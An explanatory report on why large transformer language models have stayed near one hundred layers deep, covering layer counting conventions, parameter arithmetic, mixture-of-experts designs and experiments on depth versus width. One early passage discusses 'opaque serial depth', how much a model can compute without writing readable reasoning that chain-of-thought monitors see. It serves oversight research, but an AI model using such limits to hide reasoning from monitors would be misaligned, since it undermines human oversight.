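# Why frontier transformers have stayed near one hundred layers deep

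## What depth is and how to count it

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly all such models are transformers, a kind of neural network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below it. The model's depth is the number of layers in the stack.

Depth has changed little as models have grown. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* (2026), a catalogue of 111 models, starts with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which had 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has nearly 1,900 times as many parameters (2.8 trillion) but less than twice as many layers (93).

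### How a transformer processes text

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. LongCat-Flash, a model from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, according to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025). An embedding table assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, or hidden dimension, which is 6,144 in LongCat-Flash.

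Every layer takes in one vector for each position in the text and outputs a vector of the same length for each. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The computation from input tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. The software running the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts the next forward pass, so an answer of 500 tokens normally takes 500 passes.

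Each layer has two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward network. In attention, the model computes query, key and value vectors from the vector at each position. It scores each query against the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to take a weighted sum of the values. Attention is the only step in an ordinary transformer that moves information between positions. The feed-forward network processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original length.

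If *x* is the vector that enters a layer and *y* the vector that leaves it, then:

*h* = *x* + Attention(Norm(*x*))

*y* = *h* + FeedForward(Norm(*h*))

Norm here rescales a vector to a standard size. Transformers usually apply it before each sublayer, an arrangement called Pre-LN.

The plus signs mean that each sublayer adds to the vector it receives instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. What the embedding table and the early layers add stays in the stream, though later additions can be so large that they obscure it. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from one of Meituan's early experiments. The first attention sublayer's output was about ten times as large as the embedding it joined, so little of the token's own signal came through. Amplifying the embedding improved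 the model.

### What has to happen in order

Layer 2 cannot start processing a position until layer 1 has finished there, because layer 1's output is part of layer 2's input. The same is true of each later layer and the one before it, so the layers must run one after another at each position, however much hardware is available.

A transformer must run its layers in sequence, but it can process all the positions of a prompt at the same time. To compute the vector for position 500, a layer needs only the vectors that the layer below produced for positions 1 to 500, not its own output for position 499. A model with 96 layers therefore takes 96 sequential layer-steps to process a prompt, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 1,000. The longer prompt requires far more arithmetic, but the hardware does it in parallel across positions.

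This layout restricts where a result can go. Suppose layer 60 computes a result at position 200. Layers 61 and up can use it at that position and, through attention, at every later one, but layers 1 to 60 at position 201 cannot, because attention in a given layer can use only what earlier layers produced. In an ordinary transformer, late layers can pass information back to early ones only by emitting a token, which enters the first layer on the next pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) builds on this point, which it takes from earlier work by Korbak and colleagues.

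A generated token also carries little information from the last layer back to the first. One choice among 131,072 tokens carries at most 17 bits, whereas the vector at the top of LongCat-Flash holds 6,144 numbers. If a task takes more sequential steps than a model's layers provide, the model has to spread the work over many tokens, as it does when it writes out intermediate reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before its answer.

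The number of layers matters for oversight because it limits how much a model can work out before it has to write down intermediate steps. People who monitor a model by reading its chain of thought will see a long calculation only if the model has to write it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the term *opaque serial depth* for the longest computation that can run without passing through readable text.

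### Depth, width and the number of parameters

The parameters of a transformer sit mostly in the matrices of its layers, so a rough count is easy to derive. Write *d* for the width and *L* for the number of layers. Attention in its original form uses four matrices of size *d* × *d*: one each for the queries, keys and values, and one that mixes the result before it joins the residual stream. That makes 4*d*² parameters. The feed-forward network conventionally expands the vector to four times its length and then shrinks it again, which takes one matrix of size *d* × 4*d* and another of size 4*d* × *d*, or 8*d*² parameters together. One layer thus has 12*d*², and the model as a whole has about

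*N* ≈ 12 × *L* × *d*²

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is a good test of the formula. It has 96 layers and a width of 12,288. The square of the width is about 151 million, and twelve times that is 1.81 billion parameters per layer, or 173.9 billion across all 96 layers. OpenAI reports 175 billion. The embedding table, which the formula leaves out, accounts for about 0.6 billion of the difference, and most of the rest is rounding.

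In the formula, the parameter count is proportional to depth and to the square of width. The largest GPT-2 had 48 layers and a width of 1,600. GPT-3 had twice the depth and 7.7 times the width. The added depth doubled the parameter count and the added width multiplied it by another 59, so GPT-3 had about 118 times as many parameters. A very large model therefore need not be very deep, though the arithmetic doesn't explain why OpenAI divided the growth this way. A designer could have used the same number of parameters in a much deeper, narrower model.

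The factor of 12 is a convention, and some models depart from it. Raschka lists IBM's Granite 4.1 with 64 layers, a width of 4,096 and 30 billion parameters, but the formula gives only 12.9 billion, less than half that total. Its attention uses fewer parameters than the formula assumes, because groups of queries share keys and values. The additional parameters must be in the feed-forward networks, which use three matrices instead of two and would have to expand the vector roughly eightfold to make up the total.

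### Mixture of experts

Granite and GPT-3 are dense models, meaning that every token makes use of all the parameters in every layer. Most of the largest recent models with published designs are not dense. They are mixtures of experts (MoE), in which a layer holds many feed-forward networks, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token. The output is a weighted sum:

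MoE(*x*) = *g*₁*E*₁(*x*) + *g*₂*E*₂(*x*) + … + *g*ₙ*E*ₙ(*x*)

Here *E*ᵢ is the *i*-th expert. The weight *g*ᵢ is the router's score for that expert if the router selects it as one of the *K*. Otherwise *g*ᵢ is zero and the hardware skips the expert. In LongCat-Flash, the selection also includes a correction for each expert, which Meituan adjusts during training so that no expert receives too many tokens.

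A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. LongCat-Flash has 560 billion parameters, of which 27 billion are active on average. The active count varies from 18.6 to 31.3 billion because each layer has 512 real experts and 256 dummy experts that return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 from the combined pool for each token, so a token takes less compute when more of its 12 are dummies.

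None of this adds depth, because the experts in a layer run in parallel. A layer with 512 experts adds no more steps to the chain than a layer with a single feed-forward network. The total parameter count of an MoE model is therefore a poor guide to its depth. The active parameter count is a better figure for comparing such a model with the formula above, though still a rough one.

### Why the reported number can mislead

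Developers define "layer" in different ways. In this report, a layer is one attention step followed by one feed-forward step, and depth is the number of layers a token's vector passes through in sequence. Depth usually equals the number of layers the model stores, except in looped models, which run the same layers more than once. For unusual designs, the fairest way to measure depth is to count the sublayers along the longest chain and divide by two.

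The counting convention makes the most visible difference for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, because NVIDIA counts each sublayer as a layer. The company's report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), gives 108 total layers, which would make the model deeper than GPT-3. Raschka breaks the 108 down into 48 Mamba-2 blocks, 48 expert blocks and 12 attention blocks. Mamba-2 is a more efficient substitute for attention. It stores a state of constant size as it moves along the text, whereas attention keeps a growing record of all earlier tokens (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). Both move information between positions, so the model has 60 sublayers that do this and 48 feed-forward sublayers, which are the expert blocks.

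The smallest model of the series follows the same convention. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives 52 layers, which *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) divides into 23 Mamba-2, 23 expert and 6 attention layers. The configuration file for a compact model from the company Zyphra has 80 entries for what Raschka treats as 40 ordinary layers. Mixing several kinds of attention does not by itself distort the count. Kimi K3 combines two kinds, but each of its 93 layers also has a feed-forward part, so 93 is a fair count.

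Meituan's layer counts, by contrast, understate depth. Each layer of LongCat-Flash contains two attention sublayers, each followed by an ordinary feed-forward network, plus a set of experts. A shortcut feeds the experts directly from the first attention sublayer, so that the communication they require between processors can overlap with other computation. Meituan counts 28 of these double layers. Liu and colleagues at Meituan equate 40 of them with 80 conventional layers, which puts LongCat-Flash at 56. The parameter formula gives some support to this conversion. It predicts 12.7 billion active parameters with 28 layers and 25.4 billion with 56, which is close to the actual average of 27 billion.

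The smaller LongCat-Flash-Lite has 14 double layers, according to both Liu and colleagues and *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), and the latter states that this makes 28 attention sublayers. Raschka lists the model with 28 logical layers and 56 attention sublayers, but those numbers fit the larger model.

The depth of Cohere's Command A+ is harder to count. The model card, Cohere Labs' *command a plus 05 2026* (2026), describes an MoE model with 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active. According to Raschka, it has 32 layers in which attention and the experts run in parallel. Because neither uses the other's output within a layer, each layer adds one step to the chain instead of two. Cohere reports similar quality to the sequential arrangement and better throughput.

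| Model | Layers as listed | Sublayers in sequence | Ordinary layers with an equally long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 96 | 192 | 96 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 108 | 108 | 54 |
| LongCat-Flash | 28 | 112 | 56 |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 14 | 56 | 28 |
| Command A+ | 32 | 32 | 16 |

The last column understates the depth of Command A+, which can move information between positions 32 times, while an ordinary model with 16 layers can do so 16 times. Sublayers also aren't equal units of work, since attention takes a longer series of elementary operations than a plain matrix multiplication. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether even the normalization steps should count as layers, and avoid the problem by counting elementary operations instead. The cruder count is good enough for comparing the general build of models, as long as every model is counted the same way.

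Extra layers for multi-token prediction (MTP) are a smaller source of confusion. Many recent models have one or a few of these after the main stack to predict tokens beyond the next one. They are mainly used to speed up generation. The MTP layers draft several tokens with little compute, and the main model then checks the whole draft in one forward pass. *LongCat Sparse Attention* points out that bad drafts waste time but do not affect the quality of the final text, because the main model verifies them. MTP layers therefore do not belong in the depth of the main stack, and Meituan and NVIDIA both list them separately. Catalogues are less consistent. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a 45-layer main stack for the model of that name, from the Chinese company StepFun, while Raschka shows 48 layers, probably because the total includes the model's three MTP layers.

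## The layer counts developers have reported, 2019 to 2026

Until 2022 the leading labs routinely published the dimensions of their largest language models. Since then most of the figures have come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The download includes a configuration file that lists the number of layers and the width, because software needs both to run the model.

The table covers the best-known large dense models and many of the largest MoE models through November 2026. The last two columns are identical for dense models.

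| Year | Model | Developer | Layers | Width | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2 XL | OpenAI | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5B | 1.5B |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 96 | 12,288 | 175B | 175B |
| 2021 | Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, NVIDIA | 105 | 20,480 | 530B | 530B |
| 2021 | Gopher | DeepMind | 80 | 16,384 | 280B | 280B |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | DeepMind | 80 | 8,192 | 70B | 70B |
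| 2022 | PaLM | Google | 118 | 18,432 | 540B | 540B |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 126 | 16,384 | 405B | 405B |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 61 | 7,168 | 671B | 37B |
| 2025 | Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 48 | 5,120 | 400B | 17B |
| 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 94 | 4,096 | 235B | 22B |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | 61 | 7,168 | 1.04T | 32B |
| 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | 92 | 5,120 | 355B | 32B |
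| 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 61 | 7,168 | 675B | 41B |
| 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 78 | 6,144 | 744B | 40B |
| 2026 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | 70 | – | 1.02T | 42B |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 61 | – | 1.6T | 49B |
| 2026 | Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 66 | – | 975B | 41B |
| 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 93 | 7,168 | 2.8T | 104B |
| 2026 | Step-5 Preview | StepFun | 92 | – | 600B | 27B |
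| 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta | 62 | 8,192 | 816B | 42B |
| 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 72 | – | 1T | 52B |
| 2026 | LongCat-2.5 | Meituan | 76 | – | 1.6T | 48B |
| 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 93 | 7,168 | 2.8T | 104B |
| 2026 | Hy4 | Tencent | 78 | – | 770B | 49B |

The dimensions in the rows down to GLM-5 come from the developers' papers and configuration files. Those in the later rows come from Raschka's fact sheets, which omit the widths marked with a dash. The width of Kimi K3 comes from Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K3*. For Mistral Large 4, VentureBeat reported a slightly lower active parameter count, 49 billion, when Mistral opened a preview of the model (Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*).

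Meituan counts LongCat-2.5 as 38 double layers, which the table lists as 76 ordinary ones. Google ran attention and the feed-forward network in parallel in each PaLM layer, as Cohere later did in Command A+, so PaLM's 118 layers perform only as many sequential steps as 59 ordinary layers. The table keeps the published 118 because information can still move between positions 118 times.

The table omits some large models because their layer counts aren't directly comparable. The 108 entries of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra amount to about 54 ordinary layers. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, from November 2026, stores 78 layers but runs 28 of them twice, for a depth of 106. The table also omits Amazon's trillion-parameter Ergo, released on December 1, just after the period it covers.

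### How well "near one hundred" fits

"Near one hundred layers" describes the dense models fairly well. GPT-3 had 96 layers, Megatron-Turing NLG had 105, and DeepMind's deepest model had 80. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 126 layers, is the deepest model in the table and the last dense one.

"Near one hundred layers" describes the MoE models poorly. Their median is 72 layers. Five of the seventeen have between 92 and 94, and none of the others has more than 78. The phrase doesn't fit the seven models with a trillion parameters or more well either. They have 61, 61, 70, 72, 76, 93 and 93 layers. "Between about 60 and 130" is a better summary of the largest models since 2020, though Llama 4 Maverick and several recent models with around half a trillion parameters fall below that range. Raschka lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash with 40 layers, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Small with 48 and Reflection's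 Beam with 52.

Depth doubled between GPT-2 XL and GPT-3, in about a year, but has not made a comparable jump in the six years since. The deepest 2026 model in the table has three fewer layers than GPT-3. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, compared open models using a stricter measure of depth and also found no significant growth over recent years.

Developers still choose quite different depths for models of similar size. StepFun's Step-5 Preview has 600 billion parameters and 92 layers, while Meta gave a model with 816 billion parameters only 62 layers, and DeepSeek used 61 for one with 1.6 trillion. Active parameter counts don't explain the difference, since Step-5 Preview has the fewest active parameters of the three and the most layers. If one depth were obviously correct for a given budget, the layer counts would probably be closer together.

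### Where the added parameters went

The parameter formula from the previous section makes it possible to split a model's growth into parts. Let *L* be the number of layers and *d* the width. When a developer moves from model 1 to model 2, the total parameter count *N* changes by

*N*₂ / *N*₁ = (*L*₂ / *L*₁) × (*d*₂ / *d*₁)² × *R*

The remainder *R* covers everything except depth and width. It should be close to 1 for two dense models of conventional design. If the second model is an MoE, *R* mostly measures how many parameters are in experts that a given token doesn't use.

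| From | To | Layers | Width squared | Remainder | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-3 | × 2.00 | × 59.0 | × 1.0 | × 117 |
| Gopher | Chinchilla | × 1.00 | × 0.25 | × 1.0 | × 0.25 |
| GPT-3 | Megatron-Turing NLG | × 1.09 | × 2.78 | × 1.0 | × 3.03 |
| GPT-3 | Llama 3.1 405B | × 1.31 | × 1.78 | × 1.0 | × 2.31 |
| GPT-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | × 0.64 | × 0.34 | × 17.7 | × 3.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | × 1.00 | × 1.00 | × 1.5 | × 1.55 |
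| GLM-4.5 | GLM-5 | × 0.85 | × 1.44 | × 1.7 | × 2.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K3 | × 1.52 | × 1.00 | × 2.7 | × 4.17 |

Among the dense models, most of the change in size came from width. This was already true of the step from GPT-2 XL to GPT-3, and Microsoft and NVIDIA then tripled GPT-3's size with only nine more layers. DeepMind built Chinchilla to test whether a smaller model trained on more text would beat Gopher. To reduce the parameter count to a quarter of Gopher's, DeepMind halved the width and kept all 80 layers. Llama 3.1 405B is the most balanced of these cases, with about a third more layers than GPT-3 and a third more width, but width still contributed more to the increase in size.

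DeepSeek-V3 is an exception to this pattern because it is shallower and narrower than GPT-3 but has nearly four times as many parameters. A dense model with the same depth and width would have about 38 billion parameters, close to the 37 billion that DeepSeek-V3 uses for each token.

Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's parameters are in its experts. Raschka (2025), comparing the designs of open models, reports that every layer except the first three contains 256 experts from which the router can choose, plus one that is always on. Each expert converts a token's vector from 7,168 numbers to 2,048 and back, using three 7,168-by-2,048 matrices with a total of 44 million parameters. The 58 expert layers hold 14,848 routed experts, with 654 billion parameters, or 97% of the model. A token passes through eight of the 256 routed experts in each of these layers.

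Routed experts hold the same share of Kimi K3's parameters. Moonshot lists 93 layers, of which one is dense and the other 92 have 896 routed experts each. The experts work on a compressed version of the token's vector, with 3,584 numbers instead of 7,168, so each needs only about 33 million parameters despite a larger inner dimension of 3,072. Together, the 82,432 experts have 2.72 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters.

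Kimi K3 is larger than DeepSeek-V3 partly because it is deeper. It has 1.6 times as many expert layers, with 3.5 times as many experts in each and three quarters as many parameters per expert. If Moonshot had kept DeepSeek-V3's 58 expert layers, K3's experts would have totaled 1.7 trillion parameters. The 34 additional layers add another trillion because each has 896 experts.

Z.ai, by contrast, removed layers as its models grew. GLM-5 has more than twice the parameters of GLM-4.5 but 14 fewer layers. Meta deliberately avoided a mixture-of-experts design in Llama 3, as Lockwood notes in a summary of that model, and cut far more layers when it adopted one in Llama 4 a year later. Llama 4 Maverick has almost the same total number of parameters as Llama 3.1 405B, but 48 layers instead of 126 and less than a third of the width.

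Comparisons across companies and years mix many design changes together. It is cleaner to look at a large and a small model from the same generation, since the developer usually keeps most of the recipe fixed between them. Three such pairs from 2026 look alike:

| Smaller model | Larger model | Layers as listed | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 43 to 61 (× 1.4) | × 5.6 | × 3.8 |
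| MiMo-V2.5 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 48 to 70 (× 1.5) | × 3.3 | × 2.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 88 to 108 (× 1.2) | × 4.6 | × 4.6 |

NVIDIA's layer counts are again inflated, but by a similar proportion in both models, so their ratio is still usable. Raschka points out that NVIDIA increased Ultra's width and active expert capacity as well as its depth. All three companies made the bigger model deeper, but they increased depth far less than anything else. Redwood Research finds that depth grows similarly slowly across open models, roughly as the fourth root of the active parameters.

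From GPT-2 XL to Kimi K3, total parameters grew nearly 1,900-fold, but active parameters grew only about 69-fold. GPT-3 uses more parameters per token than any MoE model in the table, and Llama 3.1 405B uses almost four times as many as Kimi K3. If depth tends to follow the active parameter count, the flat layer counts are less surprising, because that count peaked in 2022 among published models.

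This can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-235B has nearly as many layers as GPT-3, but its 22 billion active parameters are only an eighth of GPT-3's total. The explanation also doesn't account for why the designers of the big dense models, who had parameters to spare, put so many of them into width.

### Copied layouts

Counting rows exaggerates the evidence because developers often reuse an existing model's layout. The clearest case is the 61 layers DeepSeek chose for V3 in December 2024, after using 60 in V2. Moonshot adopted V3's depth and width for Kimi K2, but raised the number of experts per layer from 256 to 384. It kept this text model through several updates, up to Kimi K2.7 Code in June 2026. Mistral Large 3 also has V3's depth and width. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek redesigned the attention and more than doubled the total parameters, but kept 61 layers.

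Several dense models also have the same layer counts as earlier ones. Meta built OPT-175B in 2022 as an open counterpart to GPT-3, with the same 96 layers and width. Meta later used the same 80 layers and width of 8,192 as Chinchilla in the largest model of its first Llama series and in Llama 2 70B, and Alibaba did so in Qwen2.5-72B.

Some developers reuse a design by training an existing model further. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3 by converting 24 of its attention layers to a more efficient kind and continuing training, and Fireworks AI also made Ember-1 from Kimi K3. Other developers reuse a design to hold the architecture constant. The German consortium behind Soofi S trained an unmodified Nemotron 3 Nano design on its own mixture of German and English text, which isolates the effect of the data. Datology used the 48-layer backbone of a small Qwen3 model for its controlled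 training experiments.

A company about to spend months of computing time has good reason to prefer a layout that has already worked at full scale. Software for running it efficiently may also exist. These reasons are probably enough for a company to copy 61 layers without believing that 61 is better than 70.

Developers may have borrowed more from one another than the records show. Like GLM-5, Tencent's Hy4 has 78 layers, 256 routed experts per layer with eight in use, and the same family of attention. Tencent's previous large model had 80 layers and a different kind of attention. Raschka doesn't describe Hy4 as a derivative, though, and the matching layer count could be a coincidence.

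A rough correction is to count each known layout once. If the four models with 61 layers count as one choice and the two Kimi K3 models as another, the 17 MoE rows represent 13 choices, and the median rises from 72 layers to 76. The cluster at 61 disappears, and the choices are spread fairly evenly from the low 60s to the low 90s, with Maverick below that range. Raschka gives a similar warning in *Attention Mechanism Distribution* about a tally of the catalogue, noting that the 138 entries it had by then are individual models, not unique model families.

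The correction may go slightly too far, because DeepSeek could have picked another number for V4 and evidently saw no strong reason to. Moonshot did change its layer count, from 61 to 93 for Kimi K3. Reusing a layout is weak evidence that its depth is adequate, though not that it is best.

### What outsiders know about closed models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish layer counts for their closed frontier models. OpenAI stopped in March 2023, when it withheld GPT-4's size and architecture from the model's technical report, citing competition and safety. Google left the same details out of its PaLM 2 report two months later, and Anthropic has never released them for Claude. GPT-3 and PaLM are therefore the last OpenAI and Google flagships in the table.

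The figures still circulating for GPT-4, about 120 layers and 1.8 trillion parameters, come from leaks that OpenAI has not confirmed. They are plausible given the dense models of the time, but that is weak evidence, since anyone inventing figures in 2023 would have picked similar ones.

xAI has released the weights of two models that were first commercial products, Grok-1 in 2024 and Grok 2.5 in 2025. Both have 64 layers, well within the range of the open MoE models. OpenAI published two open models in August 2025, the larger with 36 layers and 117 billion parameters, but they were much smaller than its flagships and so are weak evidence of the flagships' depth. The direct evidence on closed models is therefore limited to two old models from one company.

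It would be easier to extrapolate from open models if they were as capable as closed ones. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo, it compared several models on a private set of software tasks from Amazon's business. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 85% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 81%, against 65% for Ergo and 59% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap depends on the test, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than both closed models on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. A lead like the one on Amazon's tasks could come from better data and more training, or from an architectural change that nobody outside the companies has seen, and benchmark scores can't distinguish between the two.

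Redwood Research says it does not know how deep closed models are. Its informed guess is that it would be surprising if any had more than twice the serial depth of the deepest open model that reasons in ordinary text. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the computational depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but this does not give a layer count because GPT-4's depth is unconfirmed.

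## Choosing depth and width for the lowest loss

Developers have built models of similar size with very different numbers of layers, which suggests that the exact number may not matter much. The first large experiment to compare models of the same size but different shapes found that shape only slightly affects how well a model predicts text. Later experiments found clearer effects, but their results conflict on whether models should be deeper or wider. Their training settings may explain part of the conflict.

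### How a shape experiment works

To compare model shapes, a researcher sets a parameter budget, such as 1.2 billion, and trains several models of that size on the same text, some deep and narrow, others shallow and wide. Because the parameter count grows with depth times the square of width, doubling the number of layers requires dividing the width by about 1.4. For example, a model with 24 layers and a width of 2,048 has as many parameters in its layers as one with 96 layers and a width of 1,024.

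Researchers usually compare models by their loss on text the models did not see in training. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 2.3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 10%. Lowering the loss by 0.1 nats raises that probability to about 11%. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

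The result can depend on what the budget includes. A narrow model has a smaller embedding table, so if the total parameter count is fixed, it has more parameters left for its layers. *DepthBench* (2026), a set of tests for comparing ways of connecting layers, therefore runs one series with the total fixed and another in which every model has 300 million parameters excluding the embedding table. A researcher can also fix the amount of arithmetic or the hours of processor time.

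The learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes a model's parameters, can also distort the comparison. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and slow if it is too low. The best rate can change with depth, so a researcher who finds a good one at 24 layers and reuses it at 96 may blame depth for poor results that the learning rate caused. *Scaling Laws for Emulation of Stellar Spectra* (2025) gives one example, from a transformer that models starlight instead of language. A rate tuned at 8 layers stayed close to the best one from about 4 to 16 layers, and retuning helped outside that range.

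### The first experiments found a small effect

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) reported the best-known early result. It covered models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, excluding embeddings, in shapes from 6 layers with a width of 4,288 to 207 layers with a width of 768. Loss seemed to depend strongly on the number of layers when the parameter count included embeddings. When it excluded them, models of different depths fell on nearly the same curve of loss against parameter count, except for those with fewer than two layers or extreme ratios of depth to width.

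The 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model with GPT-2 XL's shape. That sounds negligible, but loss falls very slowly as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues found that it follows

loss = (*N*꜀ / *N*)^0.076

where *N* is the number of parameters and *N*꜀ is a constant. To lower the loss by 3%, a developer has to multiply the parameter count by 1.03^(1/0.076), or about 1.5. A 3% penalty at GPT-3's size would mean paying for 175 billion parameters and getting the loss of a well-shaped model with 119 billion.

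By the parameter formula, the 48-layer model has 11% more parameters than the other, which by the same exponent lowers the loss by only 0.8%. Noise is a bigger limitation, since Kaplan and colleagues report that repeated runs differed by about 0.05 nats, roughly 2% of the loss at this size. Single runs therefore can't show whether 40 layers are better than 60.

An eightfold difference in depth raised the loss by at most 3%, so a moderate change probably raises it by much less. This helps explain why developers are willing to copy one another's layer counts. It doesn't explain why the counts stay near one hundred, because if depth has so little effect on loss, developers could also build much deeper models.

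### How much width a deep model needs

Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* that the flat curve obscures a width threshold below which extra layers don't help.

Their theory measures how well a model can relate one part of its input to another. They divide the positions in a text into two equal groups. A function that is just the product of one function of the first group and one function of the second cannot capture how the two groups depend on each other. More complicated functions are sums of such products, and a function's separation rank is the smallest number of products needed to express it. A function with a higher rank can capture more elaborate dependencies.

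For a simplified transformer with width *d* and *L* layers, Levine and colleagues proved that:

- if *L* is below log₃ *d*, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as 3^*L*
- if *L* is above log₃ *d*, the logarithm of the rank grows roughly as *d* × *L*

Below the threshold, each new layer roughly triples the logarithm of the rank, and a shallower model would need an impractically large width to match it. Above the threshold, doubling the depth increases the rank about as much as doubling the width, and the bounds are too loose to determine which shape is better for the same number of parameters.

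The theoretical threshold is of little practical use. For GPT-3's width of 12,288, it is fewer than nine layers, and the simplified model behind it leaves out normalization and the nonlinear functions. Levine and colleagues therefore kept only the theory's prediction that the required width grows exponentially with depth, and measured the constants on ordinary transformers.

They trained models with 6 to 48 layers and between one million and 600 million parameters. For pairs of neighboring depths, such as 6 and 12 layers, they looked for the width at which the shallower model began to lose to a deeper one of the same size. For 6-layer models this happened at a width of 214, and for 30-layer models at 824. The five crossing points they found fit the line

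ln *d* = 5.04 + 0.0555 × *L*

Each additional layer thus calls for about 5.7% more width, and the width has to double every 12 or 13 layers. The experiments also turned up an effect that the theory had not predicted. When the models were small, the deeper ones did worse than shallow ones of equal size, so a model can be too deep as well as too shallow. Levine and colleagues used the line to recommend shapes for much larger models:

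| Parameters | OpenAI's shape for the GPT-3 series | Recommended shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 24 layers, width 2,048 | 42 layers, width 1,550 |
| 13B | 40 layers, width 5,140 | 60 layers, width 4,200 |
| 175B | 96 layers, width 12,288 | 80 layers, width 13,500 |
| 1T | – | 95 layers, width 30,100 |

If this rule is right, it explains much of why layer counts have stayed flat. A dense model with 100 billion parameters should have about 76 layers, and each tenfold increase in size adds only about 19 more, so a model with 10 trillion parameters should have about 114.

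However, the rule rests on a long extrapolation. The largest recommended model is over 1,600 times the size of the largest model Levine and colleagues trained, and the crossing points stop at 30 layers. The researchers estimate an uncertainty of about 20% in the best model size for 100 layers, but this assumes that the straight line continues that far.

Developers have not followed the rule closely either. No model in the previous section's table is wider than 20,480, and Meta gave Llama 3.1 405B 126 layers where the rule implies about 87. For the width of 7,168 that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K3 share, the rule gives 69 layers, but DeepSeek chose 61 and Moonshot chose 93.

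### Newer experiments point in different directions

*Gemstones*, a 2025 paper by McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, compared 22 models with 50 million to 2 billion parameters, 3 to 80 layers and widths from 256 to 3,072, each trained on 350 billion tokens. At equal amounts of arithmetic, the deeper models had lower loss, and the ranking stayed the same on four different collections of web text. At equal GPU hours, the wider models had lower loss. McLeish and colleagues think this is probably due to the way they divided the work between processors.

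Fahim and Karim (2026), in *The Depth Delusion*, concluded that large models are far too deep. They trained 30 models, which they describe as spanning 17 million to 7 billion parameters. The most informative results come from five shapes with about one billion parameters and another five with about three billion:

| Layers (about 1B) | Loss | Layers (about 3B) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.847 | 16 | 2.553 |
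| 24 | 2.821 | 24 | 2.534 |
| 48 | 2.839 | 40 | 2.519 |
| 64 | 2.897 | 56 | 2.585 |
| 80 | 2.978 | 72 | 2.681 |

In each series, loss barely changes across the middle depths. At one billion parameters, the models with 12, 24 and 48 layers have losses within 1% of one another, much as Kaplan and colleagues would have expected. The deepest models do clearly worse. An 80-layer model can be only 1,024 wide at that parameter count, and its loss is 5.6% above the best.

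Fahim and Karim trained only two shapes at seven billion parameters. The 64-layer model had a loss of 2.417, which was 0.12 nats higher than the 32-layer model's 2.298. By Kaplan and colleagues' scaling exponent, a developer would need nearly twice the parameters to lower the loss by that much. The deeper model had 7% fewer parameters, but this accounts for only about 0.01 nats of the gap.

The paper's general conclusions are much weaker than these measurements. Its main result is that the best depth grows as compute to the power 0.12 and the best width as compute to the power 0.34. Fahim and Karim derived these exponents from a loss formula with constants from Kaplan and colleagues, rather than fitting them to their own 30 models. In the derivation, they set the formula's penalty for excess depth to zero. Without that penalty, the formula depends on depth and width only through the parameter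 count. It therefore predicts the same loss for all shapes of a given size and can't be used to determine how depth or width should grow. Putting the constants into the paper's final expression also gives about 0.28 for both exponents, instead of 0.12 and 0.34.

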